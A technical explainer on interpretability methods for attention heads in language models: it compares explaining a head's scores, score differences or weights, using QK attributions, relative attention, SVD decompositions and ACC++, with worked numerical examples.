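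The leave-one-out result is easier to understand if the errors in AttnLRP's attention rules do more harm in BERT than leaving out steering. Freezing the attention weights ignores how the other weights grow when the test masks a token, but this would matter little if most of the freed weight went to attention sinks.

These comparisons also change two things at once, because AttnLRP, unlike freezing, both sends relevance through the softmax and gives the values only half of the relevance. Halving alone changes the balance between what a head copied and what was already in the vector at the query position. In the tests of GIM on input tokens, halving and frozen normalization together gave nearly all of the improvement over ordinary gradients. A version of AttnLRP that keeps the halving but stops relevance at the weights would show how much the softmax rule contributes.

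## To explain why a head attended to a token, should one explain its score or its weight?

The attributions so far explained the model's output z, with the weights and scores as intermediate steps. To explain why a head attended to a token, one instead attributes the score or the weight to features at the query position and at the token. A feature is a direction in a model's internal vectors that corresponds to something recognisable, such as "this token is a first name". Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite each internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

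### Why the score is easier to explain

Query and key are both linear in the vectors they come from, so their product expands into a sum. Write x for the vector at the query position, y_j for the vector at token j, and M for the product of the head's query and key matrices. Then

s_j = xᵀ M y_j / √d

If x is a sum of pieces x_a and y_j is a sum of pieces y_jb, the score is

s_j = Σ_a Σ_b x_aᵀ M y_jb / √d

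Each term pairs one piece of the query with one piece of the key, and the terms add up exactly to the score. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) call these terms QK attributions in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Their pieces are the autoencoder's features, its reconstruction error, and a constant bias. They sort the pairs by size and read the features' labels.

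Their earlier method drew graphs of how features influence one another but froze attention, so it couldn't explain why a head attended where it did. They write that this omission made the graphs useless for many prompts.

Kamath and colleagues' new method uses both the weight and the score. To find which heads carried information between two features, they multiply each head's attention weight by a number that depends only on the two features and the head's matrices. This product has the same form as attention-times-gradient. They then explain the scores of the heads that carried the most information.

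### The Aunt Sally prompt

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". An explanation that freezes attention correctly shows that the model copied "Sally" from the earlier "Sally" token, but not why it attended to that token.

The QK attributions fill this gap in two stages. At the first "Sally", a group of heads attends to the preceding "Aunt". Their scores come mostly from a "first name" feature in the query pairing with a "title preceding a name" feature at "Aunt". These heads carry the information that Sally is an aunt over to "Sally". At the second "Aunt", other heads attend back to "Sally". Their scores combine a match for any name with a match for names of aunts and uncles.

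Kamath and colleagues tested the second stage by intervention. They selected heads that carried much of the information between the two tokens, roughly 3–10% of all heads, and scaled the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only within those heads' attention computation. When they removed the features, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they could get the same effect by intervening on fewer than half as many heads. They suspect that later heads otherwise compensate by attending to "Sally".

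The pairs carry more information than two separate lists of features. When the aunt is called "Mary Sue" and the prompt ends in "Aunt Mary", a "Mary" feature in the query pairs with a "token after Mary" feature at "Sue", and the aunt-name features pair with each other. The cross terms are weak, so these are two independent reasons to attend to "Sue".

### What one score leaves out

A token's attention weight depends on every token's score. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that explaining why a head attended to one position may therefore require knowing why it didn't attend to others. They can compute attributions, including negative ones, for every position, but have no automatic way to pick out the ones that matter for the competition between positions.

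Researchers sometimes handle this by hand. On a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, they found that heads attend to the right option because of a "correct answer" feature there. They checked this by weakening the feature at the correct option, B, and injecting it at option A or C.

A query feature can add the same amount to every token's score. This leaves the weights unchanged, but the feature still appears in the explanation of each score. Suppose the scores of the three-token head come from three query features, with the key side already summed:

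| Query feature | Adds to s_1 | Adds to s_2 | Adds to s_3 | α_1 without the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | −1.20 | 0.47 |
| C | 0.15 | −1.11 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Total | 1.95 | 0.69 | 0 | |

An explanation of token 1's score would attribute more than 60% of the total to A and the least to C. But removing A from the query leaves the token's weight unchanged, while removing C reduces it by a third.

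The autoencoder's bias is the same vector at every token, so pairing any query feature with the key-side bias adds the same amount to every score, unless normalization or position encoding treats the tokens differently. These pairs can be dropped from the list. Pairs of the query-side bias with key features have to stay because their contributions differ between tokens. Kamath and colleagues found that such a pair gives the multiple-choice heads a general tendency to attend to correct answers.

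Removing a feature from one token's key lowers only that token's score, so attention to it falls even if every other token has the same feature. A test shows that the feature is shared only if it removes the feature from the query or from all the keys at once. The Aunt Sally test changed the key at one token, so it doesn't establish its conclusion by itself. The conclusion is still plausible, because a feature for the names of aunts and uncles is unlikely to be equally active on the other words.

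#### The same problem in image classifiers

Lerma and Lucas (2023) deliberately built a misleading shared term in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*. They added ten times the summed activations at the top-left position of the last pooling layer of VGG19, an image classifier, to the score of every class. This left the class probabilities unchanged.

They then drew heat maps with Grad-CAM. For a photograph with a football, the map based on the class's pre-softmax score moved from the ball to the top-left corner, and it moved to the same corner for other classes and images. The map based on the probability stayed where it was. Further training wouldn't remove the added connection, because it doesn't affect the loss and so receives no gradient.

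Their softmax is over classes instead of tokens, so the case is only an analogy for attention. It proves that an explanation of one score can be wrong even when the model's behaviour has not changed, but it is not evidence that trained heads contain large shared terms. The argument about training still applies to attention. A term that adds the same amount to all of a query's scores does not affect the loss through that head, so training puts no direct pressure on the model to remove it.

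#### Winning because the others lose

A token can also receive the most attention weight with a score that needs no explanation. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026), which presents a tool for studying attention heads, describes a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attends to the odd one out. The researchers generated 185 sentences that list five cities and claim they are all in one country, although one is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own.

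After Luger and colleagues subtracted the averages, a country's query had a cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with those of foreign cities. The head therefore attends to the foreign city by lowering the scores of the others. For example, if four cities have a score of −2 and the foreign one has 0, the foreign city gets a weight of 0.65 and each of the others gets 0.09. Explaining the foreign city's score would not show why the head attended to it, since all the relevant terms are in the scores of the other four.

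### The difference between two scores

The simplest repair is to explain a comparison. The softmax divides the exponentials of both scores by the same total, which cancels when one weight is divided by the other:

α_j / α_k = exp(s_j − s_k), so s_j − s_k = ln(α_j / α_k)

For tokens 1 and 2, the difference in scores is ln(0.7 / 0.2) = 1.25. Like the score itself, the difference is an exact sum over pairs of features, and terms shared by both tokens cancel. In the table above, A and B contribute nothing to this difference and C contributes all of it, so C explains why the head attended more to token 1 than to token 2. The difference between tokens 1 and 3 is 1.95, of which B contributes 1.80, so B is mainly why the head attended more to token 1 than to token 3.

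One has to choose the competitor, though, and a long text has thousands. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) avoids the choice by using what it calls relative attention, the token's score minus the unweighted average of all the other scores. For token 1 this is 1.95 − (0.69 + 0) / 2 = 1.60. It is always positive for a token with more than an equal share of the weight.

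A token can have high relative attention but little weight. With scores of 0, 5 and −20, the first token's relative attention is 7.5, but its weight is under 0.01. The plain average counts the token with almost no weight as much as the one with nearly all of it, so a component that lowers the −20 further would get credit for the attention to the first token. Differentiating the log odds of the weight, ln(α_j / (1 − α_j)), avoids this because it compares what a feature adds to token j's score with the average it adds to the other tokens' scores, weighted by their attention weights.

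In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) tested whether relative attention, a difference between scores, breaks down into a few parts. They used a singular value decomposition, which requires no autoencoder. It writes the head's matrix M as a sum of paired directions, one for the query and one for the key, and so splits every score into one term per pair. They reason that if a head attends because of a few features, the terms of the difference, rather than those of the score itself, should be sparse.

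For the name task in Pythia-160M, one to four terms were typically enough to reach the full relative attention at heads that earlier work had linked to the task. This sparsity grew during training and vanished when Franco and colleagues randomly rotated the directions, so it doesn't come only from a few large singular values. The count somewhat overstates the sparsity, because it is the size of the smallest set of terms whose sum reaches the total, and positive terms can reach the total early if negative ones cancel the rest. For example, terms of 2, 2, −1 and −1 sum to 2, so the count is one.

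### Explaining the weight itself

A weight isn't a sum of contributions, although it looks like the better target because the head uses it. Suppose a token has one competitor, and two features each add 5 to its lead in score. Its weight is 0.99995. Removing either feature alone leaves the weight at 0.993, so neither seems to matter, but removing both leaves it at 0.5.

The gradient misses them too, because the softmax factor α_j(1 − α_j) is close to zero when the weight is near 0 or 1. Lerma and Lucas suggested the logarithm of the probability as a third option for classifiers, but in their preliminary tests it mostly gave maps like those for the probability itself. For attention, the logarithm fixes the problem only for weights near 0, because the rate for ln α_j is 1 − α_j, which is close to 1 for an ignored token but only 0.02 at a weight of 0.98.

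ACC++, the method from *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, averages the gradient along a path instead. To explain why a query attended to token j, it works as follows:

1. Split the query position's vector into the outputs of all earlier components, and split each output along the head's singular directions. Every combination of component and direction is a candidate i.
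2. Compute c_ik, the amount that candidate i adds to the score of token k. Over all the candidates, these amounts add up to the full row of scores.
3. Multiply all the scores by a number t that rises from 0 to 1, and let α_k(t) be the weights at each point. The credit of candidate i is

   ∫₀¹ α_j(t) [c_ij − Σ_k α_k(t) c_ik] dt

   which the software approximates with 64 steps.
4. Remove candidates in order of credit, recomputing the weight each time, until it falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the explanation.

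At t = 0 the head spreads its weight evenly, so the credits add up to α_j − 1/n for n tokens. For token 1 in the example, they add up to 0.70 − 0.33 = 0.37, of which B gets 0.18, C gets 0.19 and A gets 0. This agrees with the table, where removing B lowers the token's weight by about as much as removing C. On the saturated head with weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the credits for the top token add up to 0.65, while the gradient at the actual weights would give a total of only 0.09.

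For candidates on the key side, ACC++ removes a component's contribution along a direction from every token at once, so that a contribution shared by all tokens isn't mistaken for a reason to attend to one of them. The threshold is between 1.5 and 2.5 times an equal share of the attention weight. The distribution of weights bends in this range across several models and tasks, but the ACC++ paper calls the threshold a heuristic.

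#### What the explanations look like

ACC++ builds a graph for each prompt by explaining the attention of heads that directly affect the answer, then the attention of the heads that feed them, and so on. Its predecessor, Franco and Crovella's method, used relative attention instead of the weight. The table gives average graph sizes on the name task.

| Model | Nodes, relative attention | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, relative attention | Edges, ACC++ |
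|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

The smaller graphs matched the reference circuits about as well as the larger ones. Explaining the weight is probably part of the reason, since relative attention credits components for lowering the scores of tokens that already get almost no weight. But ACC++ also selects components and directions in pairs, while its predecessor selected them separately, and the table doesn't isolate the effect of either change.

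The researchers had a language model write a short description of each candidate that ACC++ selected. A judge model then checked whether the description fit texts that strongly activated the candidate better than it fit random texts. By this test, 63% of the candidates were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The test filters out noise, but a vague description can still pass it.

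One finding depends on explaining attention prompt by prompt. GPT-2 small has a head that copies the right name into the answer, and it attends to that name for different reasons depending on whether the name comes first or second. When the right name comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly", the head attends to "Kelly" because four earlier heads mark it as the second item of a pair. When the right name comes first, this mark can't identify it, and the head relies on more general cues about parallel structure.

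#### Tokens that a head passes over

Explaining the weight works poorly for showing why a head did not attend to a token. The credits add up to α_j − 1/n, which for an ignored token is at most 1/n in size. In a text of 100 tokens, the credits for a token with a weight of 0.001 add up to only −0.009. The log ratio of two tokens' weights has no such limit. Compared with a token whose weight is 0.7, the log ratio is ln(0.001 / 0.7) ≈ −6.6, and we can read off each feature's share of it.

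Explaining the difference between two tokens' scores shows why the head preferred one to the other, while explaining a token's weight shows what would have to be removed for the head to stop attending to it. Explaining a single score shows neither unless the other tokens' scores are known.

### Rules that one prompt doesn't reveal

Feature-level work since 2025 has mostly continued to explain one query and one token at a time. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) splits the interaction between two positions into query and key features, in a model trained further to make its attention sparse. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds the interacting features without training autoencoders or anything else. HeadVis computes QK attributions for any query and token on demand.

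Such attributions can suggest an experiment. In one text about a trip to Zambia, the odd-one-out head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". The pair of features that contributed most to the score was an Ivory Coast feature in the query and a Zambian feature at "a", which an earlier head had put there. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. When they replaced it with each of the other 51 African countries, the median weight was 0.27.

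But attributions for single prompts don't establish a general rule for when a head attends. Another head connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The attributions paired a feature for "1" with a feature for the three digits, which suggested that the head does this for all years from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, however, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

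An explanation of a head's attention can miss a rule that depends on competition between tokens. Luger and colleagues point out that a head can implement "attend to A if present, otherwise B" just by giving A higher scores. Suppose A scores 10, B scores 5 and ten other tokens score 0. B's weight is 0.007 when A is in the text and 0.94 when it isn't, but B's score and every feature's contribution to it are the same in both cases. Explaining B's weight in the text without A also misses the rule, because A isn't there to receive any credit. Luger and colleagues say their approach would miss such logic and that they would like to know how often heads use it.
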